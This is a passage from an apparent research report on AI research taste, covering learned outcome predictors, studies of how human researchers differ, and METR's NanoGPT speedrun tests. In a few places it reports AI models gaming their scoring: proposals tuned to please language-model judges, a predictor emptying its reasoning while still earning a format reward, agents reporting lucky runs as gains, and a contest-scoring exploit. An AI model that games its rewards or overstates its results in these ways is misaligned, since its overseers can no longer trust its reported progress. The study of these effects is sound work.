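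The skill carried over to papers from 2025, which were newer than anything in the training data, with an accuracy of 83.1%. Training the same base model only on computer science still raised its accuracy in physics from 64% to 71%. The main citation-trained model could also predict which of two conference submissions had received better review scores, so it had evidently learned something general about what researchers value.

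Of the predictors here, this one comes closest to problem choice. But citations measure what other researchers take up, which depends on fashion and how many people work in an area as well as merit. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. A company might also do better in a neglected area than in one where hundreds of groups are about to publish.

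### Narrow use and narrow origin

A predictor can be narrow in two senses. It has a *narrow use* if it is used only to estimate or rank results. It has a *narrow origin* if its developers built it without a general model, for example from a table of past experiments. The Robot Scientist was narrow in both senses. The learned predictors described so far have a narrow use, but all started as general language models. Those inside Meta's agent had no extra training, so they were general models with particular instructions.

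A predictor's accuracy depends a lot on the general model it is trained from. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. Tong and colleagues trained five sizes of one model family on citations, and final accuracy rose from 62% for the smallest to 82% for the largest. The training pairs seem to make better use of knowledge already in the model.

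*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison, between Claude Opus 5 and two simple statistical methods. The task was to predict how much each change would improve on a starting point, using data from 2,653 real experiments in nine settings, totalling about 172,000 GPU-hours. Of the two statistical methods, nearest-neighbour prediction averages the results of the most similar past experiments, and ridge regression fits a weighted sum of an experiment's features. Opus 5 received the past results in its prompt, with no further training.

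The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The first column uses past experiments from the same setting as the test, and the second uses only those from other settings. The columns cover different tests, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings |
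|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Given records from the same setting, the simple methods did slightly better than Opus 5, a leading general model that had no records and relied on general knowledge. They did much worse than Opus 5 when their records came from other settings. For example, the nearest-neighbour method predicted that switching to a variant of an optimizer called Muon (a method for updating a model's parameters) would bring an improvement of 0.018, because such switches had usually helped in the other settings. But the model in the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

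Eli Lifland thinks taste is fairly general, while Oliver Sourbut thinks it depends on recent local experience, and these results suggest that both are partly right. General knowledge lets a predictor interpret a result from somewhere else, but local records improved the rankings more than anything else Wang and colleagues tried. In one setting with 13 language models, the weakest model with records (0.64) ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.62). Takeoff models that make taste depend only on general capability leave out the improvement from local records.

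A narrow predictor can still be good enough where conditions are stable and records are plentiful. The nearest-neighbour method and Opus 5 were each given records of 457 past experiments and asked to pick three of 16 ways to make a trained model run faster. The nearest-neighbour method lost less by missing the best option. More elaborate statistical models might do better than both, especially at a company that has logged its own experiments for years. For anyone else, the records take a lot of compute to produce, about 65 GPU-hours each in this collection.

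The advantage of special training may also be shrinking. In 2025, general models did little better than chance on the pairs from conference papers. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no training on citation pairs, scored 81.6% on the test where the best specialist scored 82.7%. These are different tests, so the results don't establish a trend. But a company with access to a strong general model may gain more from giving it good records than from training a separate predictor.

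An outcome predictor can draw on everything a general model knows about training and still do nothing but rank experiments. Drexler argues that a system can have a bounded task without having bounded knowledge. He gives the example of translation, where knowing more about the world improves the translations without broadening the translator's task.

### Old data, gamed judges and missing ideas

All the learned predictors get their idea of what works from past research, which may be a poor guide to something new. The Muon case and the small model's poor results outside NLP show how much worse a predictor does when new work doesn't resemble its training examples. This is mainly a problem for predictors that aren't built from a general model, since a general model at least has other knowledge to fall back on. Human researchers also learn from the past, so this limit is no special reason to prefer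 a general AI researcher.

If a company runs only the experiments that its predictor recommends, it never learns how the rejected ones would have turned out, so the predictor's mistakes can go uncorrected. Foster and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their data, because the agent had given programs that looked promising more chances to improve. A company can reduce the problem by running a few rejected experiments at random, which takes compute but not much intelligence.

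A model trained against a predictor can also learn to game it. Tong and colleagues used a small version of their citation model as the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the second model's ideas to those it produced before training 81.5% of the time. But when the reward came from an ordinary model without citation training, the panel still preferred the trained model's ideas 73% of the time. Training may have taught the model to write the kind of proposal that language models like, and nobody tested the ideas by experiment.

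In Meta's agent, by contrast, a candidate that fools the predictor wastes one run and then gets a low score. Gaming is therefore a reason not to let predictions replace experiments, whether the predictor is narrow or general. Wen and colleagues found that people can be fooled too, since mathematically complex but ineffective ideas often misled their human experts but did not mislead their system. They also tested whether the system relied on any of 289 superficial features and cleared 255, but could not rule out such shortcuts entirely.

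The predictor can also game its reward. Mule and colleagues rewarded one version of their model for correct answers and for formatting its reasoning correctly. It stopped giving reasons but still earned the format reward, and when they penalized short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Its answers were still right 73% of the time. Another version, first trained on examples of real explanations, kept giving coherent reasons and was about as accurate. Either version would work for a team that only needs a ranking, but a scientist who wants to know why an idea looks promising would need the second.

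The most direct argument against a narrow use is that predictors rank ideas that something else has proposed. If all the candidates are small adjustments to a method that can't work, even a perfect ranking won't find one that does. Choosing the best of the 15 candidates every time would have raised the score of Meta's agent from 0.684 to 0.748. Any further improvement would have to come from better candidates, a different way of searching or more compute.

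Defenders of narrow tools can answer that proposing ideas is one more service such a tool could provide. In Meta's agent, one language model both wrote and ranked the candidates, with different instructions for each task, and a simple search program did the rest. This reply works well for experiment selection, because none of these parts has to manage a project. It works less well for choosing the goal, because a predictor that has learned to forecast a benchmark score can't detect that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. People chose the goal in these tests, as they did for the search systems.

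## How much human researchers differ in taste

Forecasters want to know how much researchers differ in taste because the differences help show how valuable better judgement would be, whether it came from a general AI researcher or a narrow predictor. If the best researchers learned hardly more from an experiment than average ones, better judgement would have little value. A wide spread among researchers with similar training and equipment is a sign that taste is real and valuable, and that most researchers' choices could be improved.

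A narrow spread would be harder to interpret, because researchers might all be about equally poor at guessing which experiments will work, and a machine could still do much better than any of them. Similarly, the fastest sprinters run less than twice as fast as a fit amateur, but that doesn't limit how fast a car can go. However, the argument that judgement is the scarce input relies on a wide spread, because its proponents estimate the value of better AI taste by extrapolating from the best researchers.

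### Asking insiders

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. For experiment selection alone, the median was 3.25. If the speedups from different skills multiply, that leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else, so the eight thought the best person differs from the median person more in taste than in engineering.

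These comparisons are within companies that already hire selectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. They also cite the very high pay of top researchers, but this is only indirect evidence, because a company may be paying for a researcher's reputation or to keep them from joining a rival.

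The AI Futures Project's later survey of 12 people found little sign that taste levels off near the top. It compared the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top researcher with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. The median ratio of the first to the second was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

The AI Futures Model originally gave a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.70 times the median's taste. That is close to the first survey's 3.25, but the two numbers describe different people. The 3.25 is for the best person in a company, and how exceptional that person is depends on the size of the group. The best of 1,000 people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which is also where the model puts its 99.9th percentile, so the survey answer would carry over unchanged. The best of 100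 is only about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the same answer would then imply

$$3.25^{\,3.1/2.3} \approx 4.9$$

at the 99.9th percentile. The original 3.70 lies between 3.25 and 4.9, and so do the values of 4 and 4.35 that the project's forecasters adopted in August 2026. The first survey can't tell them apart.

Eight answers are too few to estimate the wider group's median opinion precisely. Even if the sample were random, a 93% confidence interval for that median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The sample was not random, because the respondents were friends of AI forecasters and may well share the forecasters' views about AI.

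The larger problem, which more respondents would not solve, is that the answers are opinions about a hypothetical, because no company has ever consisted entirely of its best researchers. Respondents also know which of their colleagues succeeded, and success makes a person's earlier choices look wise. The surveys can show only that some insiders believe the best researchers' taste is worth several times the median researcher's, rather than 20% more or a hundred times more.

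### Shockley's eight hurdles

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley counted the publications and patents of researchers at his own laboratory and many others. The counts followed a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal. An ecologist's essay on the paper, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, estimates that the best researchers produce at least ten times the average, for perhaps 50% to 100% more pay.

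Shockley's explanation was that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through revisions. If the chances of clearing the hurdles multiply, small advantages add up to a large one. Someone 50% better than average at all eight would publish

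$$1.5^8 \approx 26$$

times as much.

Only three of the hurdles are clearly matters of taste: finding the problem, recognizing the result and knowing when to stop. If all eight hurdles contributed equally to a tenfold gap in output, those three would together account for a factor of $10^{3/8}$, or about 2.4. Shockley did not measure the hurdles separately, so the equal split is only an illustration, but it shows that researchers can differ tenfold in output while differing much less in taste.

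The hurdle model doesn't require one researcher to be good at everything, because collaborators can clear hurdles for each other, as readers of the essay pointed out in its comments. A researcher who is very bad at any one hurdle publishes almost nothing without such help. A tool that was good at a single hurdle would raise a team's output in proportion to its improvement on that hurdle, provided somebody covered the rest.

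Other readers suggested a different cause, the *Matthew effect*, in which early success attracts resources that bring more success. Suppose two researchers have equal ability, but one gets lucky with her first paper. It brings her extra funding and students, and her output then grows 20% a year faster than the other's. After ten years she produces about six times as much. This process can also generate a lognormal distribution, so we can't tell from the shape of Shockley's data how much of the gap came from ability.

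### A stable factor and a lot of luck

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) better separates the person from the circumstances because it follows the same people over whole careers. Its main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. The researchers measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

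They first found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. Most people publish their most-cited paper fairly early, but only because that is when they publish most of their papers.

If luck were everything, physicists who published equally often would have similar records, and they do not. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled the citations to a paper as

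$$c = Q \times p,$$

where $Q$ is a fixed number for each scientist and $p$ is the potential of the particular project, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. The logarithm of $Q$ had a variance of 0.21 and the logarithm of $p$ a variance of 0.93. The person therefore accounts for

$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.93} \approx 18\%$$

of the variation between papers, and the luck of the project for the rest.

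The personal part is still large. One standard deviation of $Q$ multiplies citations by about 1.6, and a physicist at the 99.9th percentile gets 4.1 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist does from equally promising projects. The corresponding figures for taste in the AI Futures Model were 1.5 and 3.7. The two pairs are strikingly close, given that the first comes from citation records and the second from forecasters' judgement, but the match may be a coincidence, since citations to physics papers and progress per AI experiment are different things.

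Luck matters so much that a difference in ability is hard to see in a few projects. If a physicist at the 99.9th percentile and a median one each publish a paper, the median physicist's paper will get more citations about 15% of the time. Against a physicist one standard deviation above the median, it will get more about 37% of the time. Sinatra and colleagues needed around 20 papers to estimate someone's $Q$ to within 10%. A researcher at an AI company may make only a few big bets a year, so when colleagues name the best researcher in the company, their choice partly reflects luck.

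$Q$ was also stable. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, and for 95% of them $Q$ changed no more than it would by chance. If taste were a big part of $Q$ and grew steadily with experience, $Q$ should rise over a career. One possible explanation is that taste levels off, as in Oliver Sourbut's model, once new learning only replaces what has gone out of date. Another is that most of the improvement comes during a physicist's training, before there are many papers to count. But the result gives a company little reason to expect that more years of practice will improve its researchers' taste.

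### What else is in Q

$Q$ probably includes taste, along with technical skill, clear writing and anything else that stays with a scientist for decades. The model describes the choice of project as luck and $Q$ as the ability to make the most of whatever project comes along. But a physicist who reliably chose better problems would get more citations on paper after paper, which would raise their calculated $Q$.

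Reputation and resources also last for decades. In *New study*, Northeastern University's announcement of the results, Sinatra says $Q$ is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives the work. She adds that it may reflect the institutions where the scientist studied and worked, the location and even gender. Sinatra and colleagues looked for a simple cause of the differences in $Q$ and did not find one.

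Scientists with a high $Q$ published somewhat more papers, but the correlation is only about 0.34, so a high $Q$ mostly doesn't come from working harder. Leaving out any one collaborator hardly changed a scientist's $Q$. Productivity was also a poor substitute for $Q$. A physicist with a $Q$ of about 1.2 needs at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a physicist with a $Q$ of 10 can expect one with 250 citations from 100 papers. Of the measures that Sinatra and colleagues tried, $Q$ was the best at identifying Nobel laureates and the number of papers was the worst.

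The sample could understate the spread because it excludes physicists who left the field early. They may have had lower values of $Q$ or just worse luck. The random-impact rule held in six other disciplines and under looser selection criteria, but the variances above come from the physicists with long careers.

Experiment compute is the most important resource in AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey asked respondents to imagine swapping the staff while the compute budget stays fixed, which in principle accounts for differences in compute. But respondents formed their impressions in companies where successful people can often get more compute. A cleaner test would be to give many researchers the same problem and hardware and see how far each gets.

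### How well researchers recognize good work

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested whether experts agree on which work is good, by sending some submissions to two separate committees. One might expect them to agree if some researchers have much better taste than others.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, from 2014. The two committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each accepted a little under a quarter of its papers, so committees that chose at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers when the conference repeated the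 experiment in 2021 with 882 papers.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts about seven years later. Scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, many of which came out elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

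This is partly a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation is harder to find when one variable has a narrow range. Luck also matters. If most of the variation in citations comes from the circumstances of each project, even excellent judges would predict citations badly.

Still, the result fits with other evidence that experts are not very good at judging one another's ideas. The specialists whom Wen and colleagues recruited did about as well as chance when comparing difficult pairs of ideas, and AI safety researchers often disagree about which research proposal is better. Anyone who thinks researchers differ widely in taste has to explain why these findings don't show it.

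The most likely explanation is that judging a stranger's paper in a few hours is a different task from choosing one's own next experiment. A researcher who has spent six months on a problem knows which runs failed, which measurements are noisy and which parts of the code nobody trusts. This kind of knowledge helped the language models that Foster and colleagues tested, and good researchers may get much of their advantage from using it well. If so, a company can't measure its researchers' taste by asking them to rate abstracts, and an AI system's score on such ratings is weak evidence of how well it would run a project.

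### What happens when researchers change fields

If a researcher's taste depends on knowledge of one project or field, it should get worse when they move to another. Hill, Yin and colleagues (*The pivot penalty in research*, *Nature*, 2025) measured how far researchers moved by comparing the journals cited in each of millions of papers with those its authors had cited in the previous three years. They made a similar comparison for patents, using technology categories.

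Papers were less likely to be highly cited the further they were from their authors' earlier work. Of the papers closest to that work, 7.4% were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Hill and colleagues found a penalty for larger moves even when outside events prompted them. Some researchers had to move because another team retracted a paper they had been building on, and others moved into COVID-19 research when the pandemic began. The study used these events to address the possibility that researchers move when their work is going badly, so that weaker researchers make the bigger moves.

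The drop from 7.4% to 2.2% in the rate of top papers exaggerates the change in a typical paper's impact. If citations vary as much as they did among the physicists Sinatra studied, a typical paper after the largest moves has a little over half the impact of one close to the researcher's previous work. That is equivalent to losing about 1.3 standard deviations of $Q$. This conversion is rough because it applies figures from physics to all of science, but it suggests that familiarity with a field affects impact about as much as the difference between a median researcher and one at the 90th percentile.

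Lost taste may not explain the whole penalty, since a newcomer also lacks technical skills, contacts and a reputation in the new field. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggests that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of it. For example, work that brings an idea into a new field may take longer to win recognition. The reviewer also questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

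These results favour Sourbut's view that taste is local over Lifland's view that it is relatively general. But the penalty is an average, so it doesn't show whether good researchers lose more than others. If they lose the same proportion, a physicist with 4.1 times the median impact would still have about 2.3 times the impact of a median colleague who had not moved. If the best researchers lose nearly all of their advantage, their skill was local. Comparing high-$Q$ and low-$Q$ scientists who make moves of the same size would help distinguish these cases.

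It is also unclear how much of the penalty would apply to an AI system. People specialize because they don't have time to read everything, whereas a large language model is trained on a good deal of writing about every field. It would still lack the unpublished experience of a particular laboratory, which a company could supply from its records.

### Whether scientists choose well as a group

Comparing individuals also leaves out how well their choices fit together. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) studies this in biomedical chemistry. It represents knowledge as a network of chemicals and other biomedical entities, in which two entities are linked if a relationship between them has been published. Choosing an experiment means choosing which possible link to test.

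"Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery" inferred scientists' typical research strategy from millions of papers and patents published over 30 years. Scientists mostly tested links around molecules already known to be important, and rarely links between molecules far apart in the network of known relationships. Their choices also grew more conservative over time. This strategy works well when a field is new, and it produces the steady output that a career requires. It is inefficient in a mature field, because many scientists study the same few molecules.

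Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of alternative strategies on part of the network and found some that would uncover it much faster. Taking more risks would help, and so would publishing failed experiments, since other scientists could avoid repeating them.

A researcher with an excellent record may therefore be very good at choosing experiments that advance a career, which aren't necessarily the ones from which the field learns most. If the best scientists respond to the same incentives as everyone else, the spread among them understates how much better experiment selection could be. Much of the improvement doesn't require exceptional talent, because the better strategies were simple rules that a computer found by searching, and a narrow optimizer can do that kind of search. However, people chose both the network used in the simulations and the measure for scoring strategies,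 which was how quickly they uncovered links.

Unlike academic science, an AI company can already record its own failures and tell two teams not to run the same experiment. The easiest way to improve its experiment selection might be to share results better, without changing the taste of its human or AI researchers.

### A spread of about two to five times

The physicists' 4.1 is the best measured starting point for the gap between the median researcher and a one-in-a-thousand researcher, but taste is only part of $Q$. If taste accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of $Q$, the gap in taste is 2.7 times, and if it accounts for a quarter, 2.0. The gap could also be larger, because citations may understate how much more valuable the best work is. If a paper with twice the citations is worth 2.8 times as much, the full 4.1 becomes 8.4. A range of two to five seems most defensible,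 with a fair chance that the true figure is outside it. This evidence doesn't support the guess, from the "Tastularity" argument, that the very best researchers learn ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although it is limited evidence about people that rare.

Even a spread of two would make taste valuable, but the range of two to five is too wide to settle whether better taste could set off an accelerating loop. With the AI Futures Model's December 2025 value of $\beta$, Kokotajlo's August settings produce a taste-only singularity only if the spread is above about 3.2. With Lifland's slower rate of climb, the spread has to be above about 4.6.

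The skill looks partly general. Differences between scientists persist for decades and across many projects, but those projects are mostly in one field, and moving far from it lowers performance about as much as a sizeable drop in ability. This is a reason to expect a system with good local records to compete with a more talented newcomer at selecting experiments. The human evidence on problem choice is much thinner, because neither citations nor surveys separate researchers who chose the right question from those who answered an ordinary one well.

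## When extra trials stop making up for weak judgement

A researcher with half a colleague's hit rate can catch up by running twice as many experiments, if every success adds to the total. But a team can often keep only one of the candidates it tries. Its next model will have one optimizer, for instance, so only the best candidate matters. Making up for weak judgement then takes many more experiments.

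### The exchange rate

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any laboratory. Suppose the true values of a large stock of untested ideas follow a bell curve. A team with no judgement picks ideas at random, tests them and keeps the best. The table shows how many standard deviations the idea it keeps is above the average.

| Blind trials | Value of the best idea |
|---|---|
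| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |

The first ten trials gain 1.5 standard deviations, and the last 90,000 gain about half of one.

Now suppose a judge rates 1,000 ideas without running any of them, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' true values. Such a judge would pick the better of two random ideas two times in three, which is about as well as GPT-5 did by reasoning alone in Foster and colleagues' tests. The expected value of the top-rated idea is the correlation times the value of the best of 1,000:

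$$0.5 \times 3.24 \approx 1.6.$$

One trial chosen with mediocre judgement is worth about as much as the best of 12 chosen blindly.

The team can also combine the two methods by running the judge's ten favourites and keeping the best. It can then expect about 2.7 standard deviations, which would take roughly 160 blind trials to reach.

Whether the judge is worth paying for depends on what a trial costs. Suppose each rating costs 10 cents, so rating all 1,000 ideas costs $100. If a trial costs a dollar, the team would spend less by skipping the judge and running 12 trials. If a trial costs a million dollars, the judge saves the team about $11 million.

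### Noisy results and heavy tails

So far every trial has revealed an idea's true value, but real results are noisy. If the noise varies as much as the ideas do, the correlation between results and true values is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The best-looking of 1,000 trials is then worth only

$$0.71 \times 3.24 \approx 2.3$$

standard deviations, which noiseless trials would reach in fewer than 60 attempts. It will also look twice as good as it really is, because the team has selected it partly for its luck. A noisy trial is in effect another imperfect judge, usually a more accurate and more expensive one. Rerunning the leading candidates helps, but it uses up trials.

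Extra trials help more when the values of ideas are heavy-tailed. Suppose each standard deviation doubles an idea's value instead of adding a fixed amount. The best of ten blind trials is then typically worth 2.9 times the median idea, and the best of 1,000 about 9.5 times. If the tail is heavier still, so that only a quarter as many ideas reach each doubling of value, 100 times as many trials would find an idea about ten times as good. A company that expects a few enormous successes therefore has good reason to keep searching long after it would stop if values followed a bell curve.

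But heavy tails also make judgement more valuable. When an idea's value doubles with each standard deviation, the judge's favourite still typically matches the best of about a dozen blind trials, because the heavier tail changes the ideas' values but not their order.

### From small models to large ones

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a search in which each trial took about five minutes on one GPU. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training of a model about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. In two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%. If each trial had taken a week, trying the same changes one after another would have taken more than 13 years.

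Karpathy said that the improvements were real and added up. But one kind of change that worked was a new random seed, the number that sets the random parts of a run. That suggests at least some of the gain was luck.

Researchers usually avoid expensive trials by testing ideas on small models and scaling up the winners. How well this works depends on the correlation between small-scale and full-scale results. If it is only 0.3, the winner of 1,000 small trials will on average score just under one standard deviation above the mean at full scale, slightly less than the best of four full-scale trials. Raising the correlation to 0.4 would help about as much as running 100 times as many small trials. A researcher who knows which small experiments predict full-scale results can therefore save a lot of compute.

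Good small-scale results sometimes carry over to much larger models. The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Muon cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

Other winners depend on quirks of the small model or the test. Small trials can also understate the value of ideas whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

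### The apple-picking model

In the bell-curve example, blind search keeps working but gets slower. Cunningham and Shetty's model instead has a hard limit, which explains how an AI agent can beat people on a small budget and lose to them on a large one.

They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money but can reach only the low ones, a share $\lambda$ of the total. If $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which each finds unpicked apples, the share left on the tree is

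$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

In an invented example, the agent can reach 40% of the apples on a tree and finds them five times as fast as people do for the same money. $100,000 of human work picks 63% of all the apples.

| Amount spent | Picked by people alone | Picked by an agent alone |
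|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $44,000 | 36% | 36% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $200,000 | 86% | 40% |

Running the agent twice does not pick twice as many apples, because the first run has already picked the low branches. The best plan is to spend the first $20,000 or so on the agent and the rest on people. With a total budget of $100,000, the agent and people together pick 66% of the apples, only slightly more than people would pick alone. Extra trials increase $x_A$ but not $\lambda$, which increases only if the agent can come up with better ideas.

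In practice, the improvements that agents find tend to be *shallow*, such as adjusting a constant or replacing slow code with a library call. *Deep* improvements, such as Muon, need theoretical insight or an idea from a distant field. In the model, an apple is low if agents can reach it, whatever kind of idea it is, so any argument that agents will never have deep ideas has to rest on the improvements they find rather than on the model.

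Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week to about a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. They expect each new generation of models to find harder improvements and bring another one-time jump, although frequent releases could make the jumps look like smooth progress. Agents could keep the process going without people if each doubling of their reach led to improvements that more than doubled the reach of the next generation. That would require many undiscovered improvements just beyond their present reach.

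The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that finding one improvement gives no clue to the next and by leaving out the compute that experiments use. The sharp limit is also unrealistic, since an agent that tries enough things will occasionally find a deep idea by chance. But if that happens once in a million trials, the difference between rare and impossible matters little to a company that can run only a thousand.

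### What people and agents found in the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test of the model because its public record includes every improvement. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher used Claude to classify each record by how deep the idea was and where it came from.

Most of the speedup didn't need deep ideas. Shallow and moderate improvements together gave about a 21-fold speedup, and deep ones multiplied that by only about 1.5. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries gave 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing ideas 3-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold. Inventions became more common once contributors had used up the obvious imports, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones. By METR's rough estimate, inventing an idea took about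 eight times as much effort per 1% speedup as importing one.

These figures favour search, because a program can try known techniques one after another. But they leave out the work of inventing the imported techniques. They also measure each idea's effect on only one small model, while Muon's main value lies in the larger models that now use it.

Four of the records credited an AI agent along with a human partner, and METR classified none of them as deep. This is weak evidence against agents, since recent records by people were mostly no deeper. Nobody knows how much the human partners contributed or how many failed attempts went unreported.

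### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR published a more controlled comparison. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. In the hypothetical apple-picking example, the horizon is $44,000.

METR started six models from the speedrun's 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model. To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records with a combined speedup of 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records. From both sources, METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

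GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their programs. The models had been selecting lucky runs, which happens when noise is large compared with the differences between ideas. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest confirmed speedup, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

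The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% speedup costs people. If it costs $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, which would make the agents' true horizons longer. Its set-up was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70% to 90% of the budget in most runs. But METR expected that a more efficient set-up would mainly let agents reach the same plateau for less money. The human cost of each 1% speedup had stayed roughly constant while the training time fell by half, so people had not yet reached a plateau.

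The agents' gains came mostly from tuning. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, largely by rearranging a few settings. Most of Opus 4.8's confirmed gain came from a shorter training schedule that gave more of its steps to the last stage. The best exception was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the program's data loading, a gain of about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 found it by studying its own logs to see where the time went. Neither model invented a new optimizer or network design.

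The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some worked only because of how the contest is scored. For example, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network when the prediction error was almost at the target, which the maintainer rejected as brittle.

People fail a lot too. One of the contributors tried some 30 ideas over about three days, and one worked. That idea, paired-head attention, is a new way for the network to relate words to one another, and it gave a 3.1% speedup. Karpathy's agent had nearly the same hit rate, about one change in 35, but its successes were worth only about half a percent each. In the formula for expected progress, the person's advantage was in $v$, the value of a success, and hardly at all in $p$, the share that pay off. The sixfold difference in value is only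 suggestive, because these are two anecdotes from different programs and the human one is a success story. But it shows why counting successful experiments can miss much of what good judgement adds.

### Better models and human partners

METR's July results are already dated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on its coding and optimization tasks. In the apple-picking model, this improvement corresponds to a taller robot, and it doesn't show that running the older models for longer would have had the same effect.

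The expenditure horizon also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most companies use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a trained model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

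A better model made people about 1.8 times as fast on a problem with quick trials and a clear score. The pilot can't show how much of the speedup came from better ideas and how much from faster coding. It also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

### Why research divides only partly into parallel tasks

Extra trials help less if a company can't make good use of them at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most growth models overlook this problem. A company that doubles everything in a factory can make at least twice as many goods, but if it doubles its research staff and both halves discover the same algorithm, the second half has added nothing. Extra researchers are useful only if they can do different things and combine the results.

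Some computations in training have to wait for earlier ones, so more hardware allows more runs but doesn't make each run much shorter. Research is also sequential when new ideas depend on old results. Suppose a team can afford 100 trials, and each round of ideas builds on the winner of the last round. If it runs all 100 at once, the best will be 2.5 standard deviations above average. Ten rounds of ten would give ten successive improvements of about 1.5 standard deviations each, or 15 in total. But if each run takes a week, the ten rounds take ten weeks, however much money the team has.

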